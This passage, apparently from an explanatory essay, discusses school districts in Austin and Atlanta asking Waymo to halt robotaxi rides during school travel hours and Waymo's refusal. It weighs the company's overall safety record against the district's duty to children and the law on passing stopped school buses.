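Even a precise rate would not resolve disagreements about the objective. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop offering rides while students travel to and from school, according to Education Week (2026). The Austin request covered about eight hours a day. The director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied, and the district said the company had refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record.

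Waymo's position has some merit. If its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road for eight hours could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But the district is responsible for the children at the bus stop, who don't benefit from safer rides elsewhere, and the law forbids passing a stopped school bus no matter how well a driver drives the rest of the time. Both sides could accept all of Waymo's crash data and still disagree about whether its cars should have been on those streets at 7:55 on a school morning.
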